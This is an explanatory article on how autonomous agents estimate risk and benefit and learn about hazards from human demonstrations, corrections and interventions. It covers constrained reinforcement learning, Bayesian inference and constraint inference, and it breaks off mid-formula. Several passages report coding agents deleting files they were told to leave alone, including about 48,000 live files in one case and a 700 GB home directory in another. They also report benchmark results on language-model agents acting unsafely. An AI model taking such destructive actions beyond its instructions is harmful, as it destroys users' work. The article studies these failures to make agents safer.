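# How autonomous agents learn risk and benefit from human feedback

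## What an agent's judgement of risk and benefit consists of

An autonomous agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions with little supervision. The term covers household and factory robots, programs that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and language-model agents, in which a large language model uses software tools to run commands, edit files, send messages or make purchases. Many useful actions carry some chance of harm. A robot arm that reaches for a cup can knock over a vase, and a program that tidies a disk can delete a file its owner needs. An agent's choice whether to take such an action depends, explicitly or not, on some judgement of what could go wrong, how bad that would be and what there is to gain.

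Engineers build in part of an agent's judgement of risk and benefit. People around the agent can add to it while the agent works by demonstrating the task, stopping the agent, rejecting its proposals or complaining about what it has done. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) describes a method in which a person defines and keeps refining the agent's objective, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a designer fixes it beforehand. Learning about danger from feedback is harder than learning about taste, because serious harm is rare, people may notice it late, and a single mistake can do permanent damage.

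### Four quantities in one deletion

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free disk space, and the agent finds a large folder that it can delete or leave. If the folder is disposable, deleting it is worth +1. If it is the only copy of someone's work, deleting it is worth −50. Leaving it is worth 0 in either case. Only the ratio of the gain to the loss matters.

Write p for the probability that the folder is the only copy. The expected value of deletion, meaning the average over both possibilities weighted by their probabilities, is

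(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−50) = 1 − 51p

which is positive only when p is below 1/51, or about 2%. At p = 1% deletion is worth +0.49 on average. At 5% it is worth −1.55, so an agent that is 95% sure the folder is junk should still leave it alone.

The formula contains three of the quantities that determine the decision: the probability of harm (p), its severity (50) and the benefit (1). Probability and severity together make up the agent's risk estimate. The fourth quantity is risk attitude, the weight a decision-maker gives to bad outcomes beyond their contribution to the average. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates it with two diners who both value a popular restaurant at more than twice a mediocre one and put their chance of getting a table there at 50%. One takes the chance and the other books the mediocre restaurant, though they agree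 on every number. Formal theories can express such caution, for instance by scoring an action on its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over a stated worst fraction of cases.

An agent's attitude to risk matters more as it makes more decisions. An agent that deletes a hundred folders, each with an independent 1% chance of being someone's only copy, gains 49 on average but has a 63% chance of destroying at least one person's work. Many people would refuse that risk despite the average gain.

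Severity has several sources. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language-model agents handle risk, varies six features of a situation: how harmful the action's direct output is, how many people or things it touches, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect, and whether anyone can undo it. Most of these change the size of the loss, but review mainly changes the probability that a mistake gets through. The ability to undo matters a great deal for the folder. If a backup exists and restoring it is a nuisance valued at −2, deletion is worthwhile at any p below one third.

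Different combinations of the four quantities can also lead to the same decision. Doubling the severity to 100 lowers the threshold to about 1%, and doubling the benefit to 2 raises it to nearly 4%. If we see only that a person left a folder alone, we cannot tell whether she thought it was probably valuable, thought losing it would be terrible, did not need the space, or dislikes taking risks.

### The constrained decision problem

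In reinforcement learning, a state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as which files are on the disk, which are in use and which have backups. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as deleting a file, archiving it, asking about it or leaving it alone. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for each state. A reward is a number that measures how well a step served the task. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

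If harm enters this scheme only as negative reward, enough success can pay for any amount of it, and fifty cleared folders exactly offset one lost thesis. Safe reinforcement learning, the branch of the field that deals with limits on harm, therefore often keeps a separate cost function, a number for the harm of each action in each state. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the usual formulation to the mathematician Eitan Altman's work of 1999. The agent looks for the policy that will

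maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b

Here r is the reward and c the cost of taking action a in state s at step t, E is the average over possible outcomes, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and b is the most expected cost the designer will tolerate. Suppose deleting a folder has a reward of 1 if it is disposable and 0 otherwise, and a cost of 50 if it is the only copy. If p is the probability that it is the only copy, the expected cost of deletion is 50p, so a limit of b = 0.5 allows deletion only up to p = 1%. A folder with p = 1.5% fails the constraint even though the expected reward of deleting it exceeds the expected cost by 0.235.

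The common way to solve the problem is to have the agent maximise r − λc, where λ is a multiplier that the training procedure raises when expected cost exceeds b and lowers, though never below zero, when expected cost is below b. Raising λ from 1 to 2 lowers the folder's threshold from the original 1/51 to 1/101. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that a high λ at the solution means the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce cost.

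Under a limit on expected cost, the best policy may be random. In the example, a policy that deletes a randomly chosen two-thirds of the 1.5% folders meets the limit exactly. Choosing at random may be tolerable when the cost is wear on a machine, but it is an odd way to treat someone's only copy. The stricter alternative is a limit that must hold at every step, which engineers often enforce with a filter outside the learned policy.

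*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that both averages, written E, depend on how the environment actually works, which the agent does not know. An agent that puts p at 1% expects to gain 0.49 per folder. If the true figure for such folders is 5%, it loses 1.55 per folder, even though it calculates that it is within every limit.

### Where the judgement sits in a real agent

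In a reinforcement-learning agent, severity and benefit can be explicit numbers in the cost and reward functions. The agent then estimates probability from experience or from a model of the environment. Many agents also learn a value estimate that combines all three into one number. This makes it easy to choose actions, but the estimate is hard for a person to inspect or correct, since −1.55 could represent either a 5% chance of disaster or a certain minor loss.

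Designers can instead estimate risk in a separate component. *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy* (Saisubramanian, 2024) describes robots that gather feedback about side effects, learn a model that predicts them in new situations, and plan to avoid them without giving up much of the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a similar component in the company's own coding agent. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) checks each action for destructive steps, such as mass deletion of files, before it runs. The cautious alternative is to ask the user about every file change and command.

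Written rules work alongside such a classifier. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro deny the most dangerous commands outright, including recursive deletes, which erase a folder and everything in it. Such a ban doesn't require an estimate of p. It is predictable, but it also stops the agent from deleting junk folders that it could safely have removed.

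The remaining kind of judgement is implicit in the language model, and nobody wrote it down as a number. A model can recognise a danger and still fail to avoid it. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models using 328 records of agents behaving riskily with simulated tools. In one scenario, very close to the folder example, a user's disk is nearly full and the agent deletes files without checking their importance. The models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when asked about the situation in abstract terms, and in 60% to 88% of cases when shown the detailed record. When placed in the situation just before the risky step, they acted with complete safety in only 5% to 26% of cases.

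The last figure doesn't show how often agents fail in everyday use, because the researchers chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong. Every item was also risky, so a habit of answering "yes" would have raised the recognition scores. Tang and colleagues got a more telling result when they used the same model in a separate role, as a critic that examined each proposed action, and added a step that restated the situation in abstract terms. GPT-4o's rate of fully safe behaviour rose from 9% to 72%. The model already had the knowledge, and the changes affected where the system used it.

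The models in that experiment are old, and newer ones do better, but the gap remains. Shang and colleagues cut recorded tasks off at a critical moment and had 20 models produce the next step. When some action could fulfil the request safely, the leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases. When no action could, and the model should have stopped, asked or proposed something else, they acted unsafely in 27% to 40%. Removing the chance of review before an action took effect turned 45 of 86 previously safe responses unsafe, although less review ought to make an agent more careful. In one of those cases the edited scenario also had the user authorise the action in advance, so some of the change may reflect deference to permission rather than a misjudged risk. Language models did the scoring, and the validation panel agreed with human annotators on safety in 66 of 84 checks. That level of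 agreement is enough to support the large contrasts but not to rank models a few points apart.

### Why designers cannot write the risks down in advance

Designers can successfully assign a penalty to each hazard they know about, but they can't list every hazard because their model of the world leaves things out. Saisubramanian describes a cleaning robot whose designers score it on the cleanliness of the floor. The score does not include damage to power sockets, so a robot that sprays water on them can look excellent until somebody in the house objects. Designers often discover such side effects only after deployment, through human feedback.

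The right rule also doesn't help if the agent misreads the situation. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts a case from September 2026 in which a developer told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. While clearing out an old test copy, the agent came across 614 "junctions", Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live files. It followed them and deleted about 48,000 files that it was supposed to leave untouched. The account rests on the developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted. If it is accurate, the instruction already ruled out the deletion, but the agent failed to recognise that the folders led to the live files, so in the terms of the example it acted as though p were close to zero when it was close to one.

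Safety measures can themselves cause harm. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an agent that was testing whether a clean-up script would refuse dangerous targets. The test correctly flagged the developer's home directory as dangerous. The step that tidied up after the test then reused the same variable name and deleted the directory, a failure that probably nobody had listed as a hazard.

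Commenters on the junction incident blamed the developer, with some justification, for keeping no remote backup. A backup reduces the severity of a loss even if nobody foresaw how it would happen. It is probably the best single precaution for files, but there is no equivalent for an email already sent or a vase already broken.

### What people's signals can inform

When a risk or benefit is not on the designers' list, people's reactions are often the best remaining evidence of it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts feedback by intent (to evaluate, instruct, describe, or none at all) and by whether the person volunteers it or answers a request. For risk and benefit, sorting signals by what a person does is more useful. Below, a "correction" is any human signal that the agent should have behaved differently, and an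 "intervention" is a correction that arrives while the agent is operating.

| Signal | With the folder | What it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: a person performs the task while the agent observes | The owner clears the disk herself and leaves one folder | Benefit; less directly, probability and severity; risk attitude, if the odds she faced are known |
| Correction | "You should have checked for a backup" | Probability or severity, depending on the content |
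| Intervention: a person blocks the action or takes over | The owner kills the deletion halfway | That the risk, as she saw it, outweighed the benefit |
| Approval or refusal: a yes or no to a proposed action | The owner answers "no" to "Delete this?" | Which side of her threshold the action falls on |
| Safety label: a person marks a state or action as safe or unsafe | The owner tags the folder "do not delete" | Probability of harm; severity too, if the labels have grades |
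| Silence | Nobody reacts to the deletion | Weak evidence that the probability of harm was low |

Most of these signals give evidence about the four quantities in combination. If the owner accepts the values +1 and −50 and goes by averages, her refusal means that she puts p above 2%. If losing the folder would be worth −500 to her, she should refuse at anything above 0.2%, so the same "no" is much weaker evidence that the folder is valuable. An owner who comments in words can separate the quantities that a bare "no" combines. For example, Metz and colleagues imagine an owner telling a household robot that its handling of a duster could have damaged the delicate glasses. The owner identifies the hazard, the object at stake and the action responsible, even though nothing broke.

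An approval is informative only if the person looked before giving it, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that users who face constant requests stop paying close attention. Silence is even weaker evidence. Metz and colleagues observe that an agent can read the absence of comment as agreement when people are free to comment. That reading could be badly wrong for the folder, because its owner may not look for her work until months after the agent has deleted it. Until then, she would be silent whether the deletion was harmless or disastrous.

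## Inferring hazards from demonstrations and corrections

Silence is weak evidence partly because it takes no effort. Avoiding something usually requires some effort or sacrifice, and an agent that sees a person accept this can work out how far to raise its estimate of the hazard.

Suppose a robot watches a woman carry a heavy box across a workshop. The short path runs close to a machine that the robot knows nothing about, and she takes a longer route that requires 2 more units of effort. If the machine is dangerous, walking past it carries a hazard penalty of 5 in the same units. If it is harmless, there is no penalty. The robot will soon have to carry boxes itself, so it needs to work out what her detour implies about the machine.

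### From prior to posterior

The robot starts from a prior, the probability it gives to the hazard before it has watched anybody. Take this to be 10%. It also needs a likelihood model, an assumption about how probable her behaviour would be if the hazard existed and if it did not. Researchers most often use the noisily rational model, in which a person tends to pick the better option and makes a mistake less often the more it would cost her:

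P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, the robot computes the exponential for every option the person had and divides each by their sum. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to choosing the best option every time.

The detour has a reward of −2 whether or not the machine is dangerous. The short path has a reward of −5 if it is and 0 if it is not. With β = 1, and with a vertical bar standing for "given",

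P(detour | hazard) = e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.95

P(detour | no hazard) = e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁰) ≈ 0.12

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after an observation, combines these with the prior to give the posterior, the robot's new estimate:

P(hazard | detour) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.12) ≈ 0.47

A single detour raises the estimate from 10% to 47%, because she is about eight times as likely to take the long way if the machine is dangerous. If she had taken the short path instead, the estimate would have fallen to 0.6%. After a first detour, a second would raise the estimate from 47% to 88%, provided she decides afresh each time. If she goes the long way out of habit, the second trip adds little evidence.

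These figures depend heavily on β, which nobody observes directly.

| β | Chance of a detour if there is a hazard | Chance of a detour if there is none | Estimate after one detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 65% | 40% | 15% |
| 1 | 95% | 12% | 47% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 0.2% | 98% |

The difference is large enough to change what the robot does. The detour also costs the robot 2 units, so to minimize expected cost it should take the detour whenever the probability of a hazard is above 40%. At 47%, the short path has an expected cost of 2.35, and the robot should avoid it. At 15%, the expected cost is only 0.76, and the robot should take the short path past the machine. A designer who sets β to 0.2 because people are clumsy also makes the robot learn less from their caution.

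As with the folder, the robot should not simply act on the most probable hypothesis, which is still "no hazard" at 47%. Brown (2025), in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, argues more generally for agents that hedge across the objectives a person might have instead of trying to identify a single one.

The exponential form is a modelling choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it by assuming that a person chooses options that are on average within some margin of the best, and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, describes alternatives, including one that adds random noise to the value of each option and others from behavioural economics that account for people's biases. Any of these models can be used to calculate the two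 likelihoods without changing the rest of the calculation.

### Every signal as a choice

A demonstration is clearly a choice among routes. Jeon and colleagues propose that a robot can treat almost any other human signal as a choice too, if its designers specify the options the person had and the robot behaviour each option represents. The robot can then score a push or a sentence, which has no reward of its own, by the reward of the behaviour it represents.

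| Signal | Options the person chose from | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours the robot shows her | The behaviour she picks |
| Demonstration | Every route she could have taken | The route itself |
| Push on the arm | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Off switch | Switching off or doing nothing | Staying put, as against finishing the plan |
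| Instruction | Every instruction she might have given | Any behaviour that fits the words |
| Praise or punishment | One or the other | What the robot did, as against what she expected |

Jeon and colleagues treat a press of the off switch as evidence that stopping was better than carrying on, rather than only as a command to stop, so the robot can apply what it learns to later trips. Suppose the robot sets off along the short path with a box whose delivery is worth 4, and the woman switches it off. She gives up 4 units if there is no hazard and avoids a net loss of 1 if there is one. At β = 1, she would press the switch 73% of the time with a hazard and under 2% of the time without one, so the robot's estimate of the probability of a hazard rises from 10% to 82%. Her detour supported an estimate of only 47% because she would lose less by taking an unnecessary detour than by stopping the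 robot unnecessarily.

A robot can combine different kinds of signals by multiplying their likelihoods, with a separate β for each if some are noisier than others. If it saw the woman take her detour and she later switched it off, its estimate would reach 97%. This calculation is valid only if the signals are independent given her preferences, which they aren't when both come from the same mistaken belief. For example, if she wrongly thinks the machine is live, she will both walk round it and stop the robot.

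The praise row is there because people reward and punish relative to what they expected. A robot that usually scrapes the machine might earn praise for missing it by a centimetre. It should conclude that this pass was better than its usual ones, not that it was safe.

Some evidence of this kind needs no signal. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have presumably been walking round it, so the robot can infer that it should too, even though it never saw anyone do so. The kind of signal a person chooses can also be informative. Someone who hits the off switch when she could have gently nudged a robot's arm probably thought the situation was serious.

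The weak point of this approach is the list of options the person is assumed to have chosen from. A comparison shows the person both options, but with other feedback, such as demonstrations and corrections, the designer has to guess what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences, and that a robot with a bad model of the person may learn a worse objective than a designer would have written by hand.

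### When the person had no alternative

Suppose the woman in the workshop was pushing a trolley too wide for the short path. She had to take the detour, so its probability was 1 whether or not the machine was dangerous. Equal likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule, so the robot's estimate of the probability that the machine is dangerous should stay at 10%. If the robot wrongly believes she could have taken the short path, it will raise the estimate to 47% without evidence. It can also make the opposite mistake of believing an open path was blocked, in which case it will keep the estimate at 10% and ignore the evidence her detour provides.

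Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, analyse which of these mistakes is worse. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee upright. The arm is hard to steer, and her best attempt spills three quarters of the cup. Most systems that learn from demonstrations assume that the person could have shown any movement the arm can make. Her attempt spills a lot compared with those movements, so a robot choosing between "keep it upright" and "spill it" concludes that she wants the coffee spilled.

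They prove the general result for a person who always picks the best demonstration available to her. At worst, a robot that overestimates her options can become completely certain of the wrong objective, while one that underestimates them can learn nothing, because a demonstration it believes was the only one possible fits every objective equally well. They therefore recommend that robots err towards underestimating her options.

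For hazards, that advice is safe only if the robot's prior already makes it careful, because a robot that learns nothing keeps its prior. The workshop prior of 10% is not enough. The robot takes the short path, so if it dismisses a genuine detour, it will walk past a dangerous machine. A robot that overestimates the person's options can err in either direction. With the trolley, it infers a hazard that does not exist and loses 2 units a trip. But suppose the box is too heavy to carry the long way, and the woman walks past a machine she knows to be dangerous. A robot that thinks she could have gone round will cut its estimate of the risk from 10% to 0.6%. This is the coffee mistake again, and it is the worst of these errors for a robot that estimates risk, because the robot has taken a person's lack of alternatives as evidence of safety.

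A robot can't rely on eventually seeing everything a person can do, because people who are trying to teach well avoid showing their worst behavior. Jonnavittula and Losey consider someone who can either tilt a cup of coffee or overturn it. At β = 5, the chance that she overturns it even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Their method instead generates plausible alternatives from her demonstration by adding small random errors to her movement, removing some of her joystick inputs, or holding the inputs steadier than she did. If her demonstration spills less than these alternatives, the robot infers that she was trying to keep the coffee in the cup.

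Ten students tested the method on a real arm with three tasks. The researchers had deliberately made each task impossible to demonstrate properly, for instance by linking the arm's travel to its tilt so that the cup tipped as it crossed the table. The method recovered the students' intended objective more accurately than one that assumed they could demonstrate anything and one that added only random errors, and the students rated it higher. The study therefore supports underestimating what people can do when they struggle with the controls. Underestimating an expert who could have done almost anything would discard information.

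### Inferring forbidden regions

The workshop robot considered a single suspicious machine, but an agent usually isn't told what to suspect and must find out which of many places, actions or objects people are avoiding. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's objective from her behaviour, can in principle represent both the task and what she avoids in one reward function. Constraint inference assumes the task reward is known and infers what the person must have been forbidden to do.

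Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, base their version on the noisily rational model. For a set of constraints C and N demonstrated routes, the probability of the demonstrations is

P(demonstrations | C) = [exp(R₁) × … × exp(R_N)] / Z(C)ᴺ

where R₁ to R_N are the rewards of the routes and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over every route that C leaves open. If any demonstrated route breaks C, the probability is zero. The rewards in the numerator are fixed, so the only way to make the demonstrations more probable is to shrink Z(C). That means forbidding the routes that a person would have been most likely to take if nothing had stopped her, without forbidding any that she did take. The inferred constraints therefore fall where people gave up reward. In the workshop, banning the short path shrinks Z from 1.14 to 0.14 and makes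 the detour certain.

Taken literally, this rule forbids everything that nobody demonstrated, because that always makes the demonstrations most probable. The agent can then only replay them. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time. They choose the one that explains the most at each step, and stop when the next would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses the same compromise with an explicit weight that balances the probability of the demonstrations against the size of the constraint set.

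The threshold partly substitutes for a prior, but only crudely. The method treats all sets of constraints as equally plausible beforehand. With the threshold used in its experiments, one detour would be enough for it to ban the short path outright, whereas a robot with a 10% prior that the machine is harmful would still rate it as probably harmless.

In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, every constraint the method selected was real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so no sensible traveller would have made that move even if it were allowed. An agent can learn a prohibition this way only if the prohibition rules out something demonstrators would otherwise have done. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a low threshold, many of the selected constraints were false.

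The researchers also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. They had first learned what ordinary walking looked like from people crossing the empty space. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three free squares. It missed some squares the obstacle covered, although its other constraints made those squares unlikely places to walk. The method requires every demonstration to be free of violations. If one volunteer had stepped on the obstacle, the method could not have marked that square, even with the other 15 avoiding it.

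Scobee and Sastry's procedure needs a finite list of states and a complete model of how actions change them. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, remove both requirements. They illustrate the problem with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but in the real world there is a lion on it, which is missing from the simulator where the agent trains. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge, and the agent should notice that this is an odd choice for someone trying to reach the goal quickly.

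Their agent uses a neural network that gives each combination of state and action a number between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean "allowed". Training alternates between two steps. First, the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can within the current constraints. Then the researchers adjust the network to raise the numbers where the expert goes and lower them where only the agent goes. If the agent keeps choosing the lower bridge, that bridge's number drops until the agent stops using it. A further term discourages unnecessary bans by keeping all the numbers close to 1 unless there is a reason to lower them.

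Anwar and colleagues tested whether two simulated robots, one shaped like half a cheetah and the other like a four-legged ant, could learn not to go backwards beyond a certain distance, even though moving backwards was easier. Both robots performed as well as the expert when trained with the team's method or with an adaptation of a well-known imitation method. They did much worse with a simple classifier trained to tell expert behaviour from unconstrained behaviour.

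The differences grew when the researchers transferred the ant's constraints to other robots, one with a different body and task and another with two disabled legs. Only the constraints from their own method let the new robots perform at expert level. With constraints from either alternative, the robots never broke a rule, but they earned less reward than a robot that ignored the rules, because the alternatives had forbidden far too much. Both alternatives would have scored perfectly on a count of violations, so a test of learned constraints also has to measure how well the robots perform the task.

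The method covers only absolute prohibitions. A robot that has learned "never use the short path" will take a detour of 20 units to avoid a hazard worth 5, and it cannot represent an exception for emergencies. The method's mathematics also holds exactly only when actions have predictable results, which excludes many situations where risk matters.

### Corrections for reasons the robot cannot represent

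A person standing beside a robot arm can correct it by pushing it, which moves the arm off its planned path at one moment. In the usual procedure, the robot smoothly bends the rest of that path to pass through the new position, then compares the new path with the original on its features. These are measurable quantities, such as distance from people, height or speed, that the robot uses to model what the person wants. If the new path keeps further from people and is otherwise similar, the robot gives distance from people more weight and plans its next movement accordingly.

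The procedure works only if the person's reason is among the robot's features. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a person who wants a robot to carry cups close to the table. The robot's model includes the table only as something to avoid hitting. When she pushes the arm down, the robot has to explain the push using the features it has. If the push also moves the arm away from a lamp, the robot may start to avoid lamps. Keeping a probability for every objective doesn't help, because all the objectives the robot considers are wrong.

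Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β at the same time as the objective. If a person's input is improbable under every objective the robot can represent, the robot shifts its belief towards a low β, which they call low situational confidence, and learns less from the input.

The workshop example roughly illustrates the effect. Suppose the robot's model includes effort but not the machine. It then treats a detour as a mistake, with a probability of 12% at β = 1 and 40% at β = 0.2. If the robot starts with even odds on those two values, one detour raises the probability of β = 0.2 to 77%, and three raise it to 97%. The robot now treats the woman's routes as very weak evidence of her preferences, so it will not infer an odd preference from them. But it also hasn't learned about the machine, and it will take the short path unless something else happens.

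A low β can mean that a person is careless or that she has a reason outside the robot's model, and the robot should respond to these in opposite ways. The consistency of her choices can help distinguish the two. A careless walker would split her trips between the two routes, whereas someone avoiding a machine would take the longer one every time. If she chose at random, the probability of five detours in five trips would be only 3%, and it would be lower at any higher β. Such a run suggests that the model is missing something, and it is a good time for the robot to ask why she takes the detour.

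Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a harder case, in which the wrong feature explains the person's input fairly well. The robot's confidence then stays high, so there is no sign of a mistake. This will happen more often when a robot has more features, since one of them will usually fit. The researchers expect only a larger and more varied set of inputs to expose the mistake, because a wrong explanation may fit one push but is unlikely to fit all of them. Their experiments covered arm movements with a few features.

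Constraint inference has the same weakness. To transfer the ant's constraint to a robot with a different body, Anwar and colleagues restricted the network to horizontal position, the only part of the ant's state that the two robots shared. This worked because the constraint happened to be about position. If the ant had been avoiding high speeds near a wall, a network that received only positions would have learned that the area near the wall was forbidden.

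### What careful people leave out of the data

Experts who know about a danger stay away from it, so their demonstrations don't show what it does. After seeing a hundred detours, the workshop robot will be almost certain that something is wrong with the short path. But it will not have seen anyone hurt there, or what the machine looks like when it is about to hurt someone.

Severity is the hardest quantity to infer. Once a hazard is clearly worse than the detour, making it ten times worse hardly changes what a sensible person does. Suppose the robot is sure that the machine is dangerous and is trying to determine whether the hazard cost is 5 or 50. At β = 1, the woman takes the detour 95% of the time if the cost is 5 and practically always if it is 50, so ten detours in a row favour 50 over 5 by a factor of only 1.6. The robot could learn more from a person who had to choose between the machine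 and a detour of 20 units, but such forced choices are uncommon.

A detour, like the untouched folder, doesn't separate a hazard's probability from its severity. A hazard penalty of 5 could mean a bruise on every trip or a 1% chance of an injury with a penalty of 500. Only people who don't judge risks by average harm, the subject of risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning, would treat the two differently. But the two call for different precautions, since padding would deal with the bruise, while the rare injury might require a guard on the machine.

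Avoidance can also continue after the hazard is gone. If somebody repairs the machine, people who haven't heard will keep walking round it, as will a robot that has learned from them, so none of them will get close enough to discover the repair. The agent with the two bridges has the opposite problem because it learned to avoid the lower bridge rather than lions. If the lion moves to the upper bridge, the agent will walk into it.

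Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, try to supply the missing information from elsewhere. Their robot carries one object past others, such as a cup of water past a laptop, and estimates a risk for every point in its camera image. For a given pair of objects they write Bayes' rule as

P(safe | closer than d) = P(closer than d | safe) × P(safe) / P(closer than d)

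The first factor on the right comes from human demonstrations. The researchers filmed a person moving objects round other objects on a table, in seven videos lasting 30 seconds to two minutes each, and measured how close together the objects came. A small neural network learned to predict those distances for objects that look similar. The second factor, the prior, comes from ChatGPT 5, which rated about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). A separate image model matches objects in the camera image to the 338 kinds of object in those pairs.

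The denominator is how often the two objects come that close in general, including in accidents. Chen and colleagues say they cannot compute it because they would need unsafe examples, and all their videos show safe handling. They assume it is the same for every pair of objects, so it cancels out when the robot compares pairs. They acknowledge that real objects are not distributed this way, since plates are often near knives and stoves, but argue that such patterns come from particular tasks or people's own caution, and that a robot arm can put anything anywhere. Because of this assumption, the output can only rank situations. A risk of 0.6 is higher than a risk of 0.5, but these numbers are not probabilities of an accident.

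The rankings matched people's judgement in two small tests. In the first, 17 people ranked by risk five videos of a cup moving towards different places on a shelf, and another five in a kitchen. The system agreed with them on the safest and the riskiest destination in both scenes. On the shelf it put the cup beside the stationery and away from the laptop. Asked directly, ChatGPT 5 in its slower "thinking" mode agreed with people in 9 of 12 answers, and Gemini 3 in 6 of 12. The new system had an advantage because it received 20 frames of each video, while the language models received two. The comparison also rests on four judgements, one of which was close, with the system scoring the laptop in the kitchen at 0.599 and the coffee maker at 0.589.

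The second test used a robot arm in 16 arrangements of objects, with 14 people grading how risky each movement looked.

| Who planned the movement | Best grade, out of 224 | Best or second-best grade, out of 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk field with a conventional path planner | 134 | 196 |
| Person steering the arm | 62 | 191 |
| Diffusion Policy, a learned imitation method | 14 | 29 |
| GR00T, a general-purpose robot model | 13 | 31 |

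Chen and colleagues trained the two learned policies on about 30 demonstrations of careful handling, but neither learned much of that care. An explicit estimate of risk, which a planner turns into a minimum distance from each object, worked far better with a similar amount of human effort. The comparison with the human operator is harder to interpret. Raters gave the robot the best grade more than twice as often as they gave it to the operator, but they were judging risk alone and did not have to consider the longer path, so a movement could look very safe by staying much further from objects than necessary.

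Chen and colleagues also claim that combining the demonstration videos with ChatGPT's ratings matches human judgement better than using either alone. They support this mainly with example images in which the combination detects dangerous objects that one or the other misses. The claim is plausible because seven videos can't cover many objects and ChatGPT's ratings don't account for distance. Without separate scores for the videos and the ratings, it is hard to know how much the human demonstrations contributed.

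The workshop robot could use a system like this to guess that it should keep its distance from an unfamiliar machine with exposed blades, even if it had never seen anyone avoid one. To decide whether keeping its distance is worth 2 units of effort, it would still need the probability of an injury and its severity in the same units. A ranking provides neither, and the people in the videos had no accidents from which to estimate them.

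## Inferring how much risk a person will accept

Even given the probability of an injury and its severity in units of effort, a robot could not reliably infer which route its owner would want it to take. People who agree on the odds and the value of each outcome can still choose differently, like the two diners who disagreed about gambling on the popular restaurant. Clatterbuck and colleagues add a third diner, who makes the same booking as the cautious diner, at the mediocre restaurant, but does so because he dislikes the popular restaurant's food. If the popular restaurant started taking reservations, only the cautious diner would switch, so an assistant that mistook the third diner's taste for caution would book him the wrong restaurant.

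### What averages leave out

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much the person values it, and ranks actions by

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each u is its utility. The folder's +0.49 is a sum of this kind. Because only the average counts, the theory rates a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 exactly as highly as one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both average 4.5.

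Most people care about the spread of possible payoffs. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Charles Holt and Susan Laury had people choose ten times between a safer lottery, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who considers only the average payoff would choose the safer lottery four times and then switch. Depending on the condition, 56% to 81% of participants switched later than that, and only 6% to 15% switched earlier.

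Expected utility can account for some of this caution if each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the one before, but it cannot account for a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais found in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices are about whether to swap an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. Most people refuse the swap when it means giving up a certainty and accept it when it does not. No set of utilities for $0, $1 million and $5 million produces both preferences.

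### Ways to measure risk

For an uncertain benefit X, the average over the worst fraction α of cases, or CVaR, has the formula

CVaR = the largest value, over all x, of x − E[max(x − X, 0)] / α

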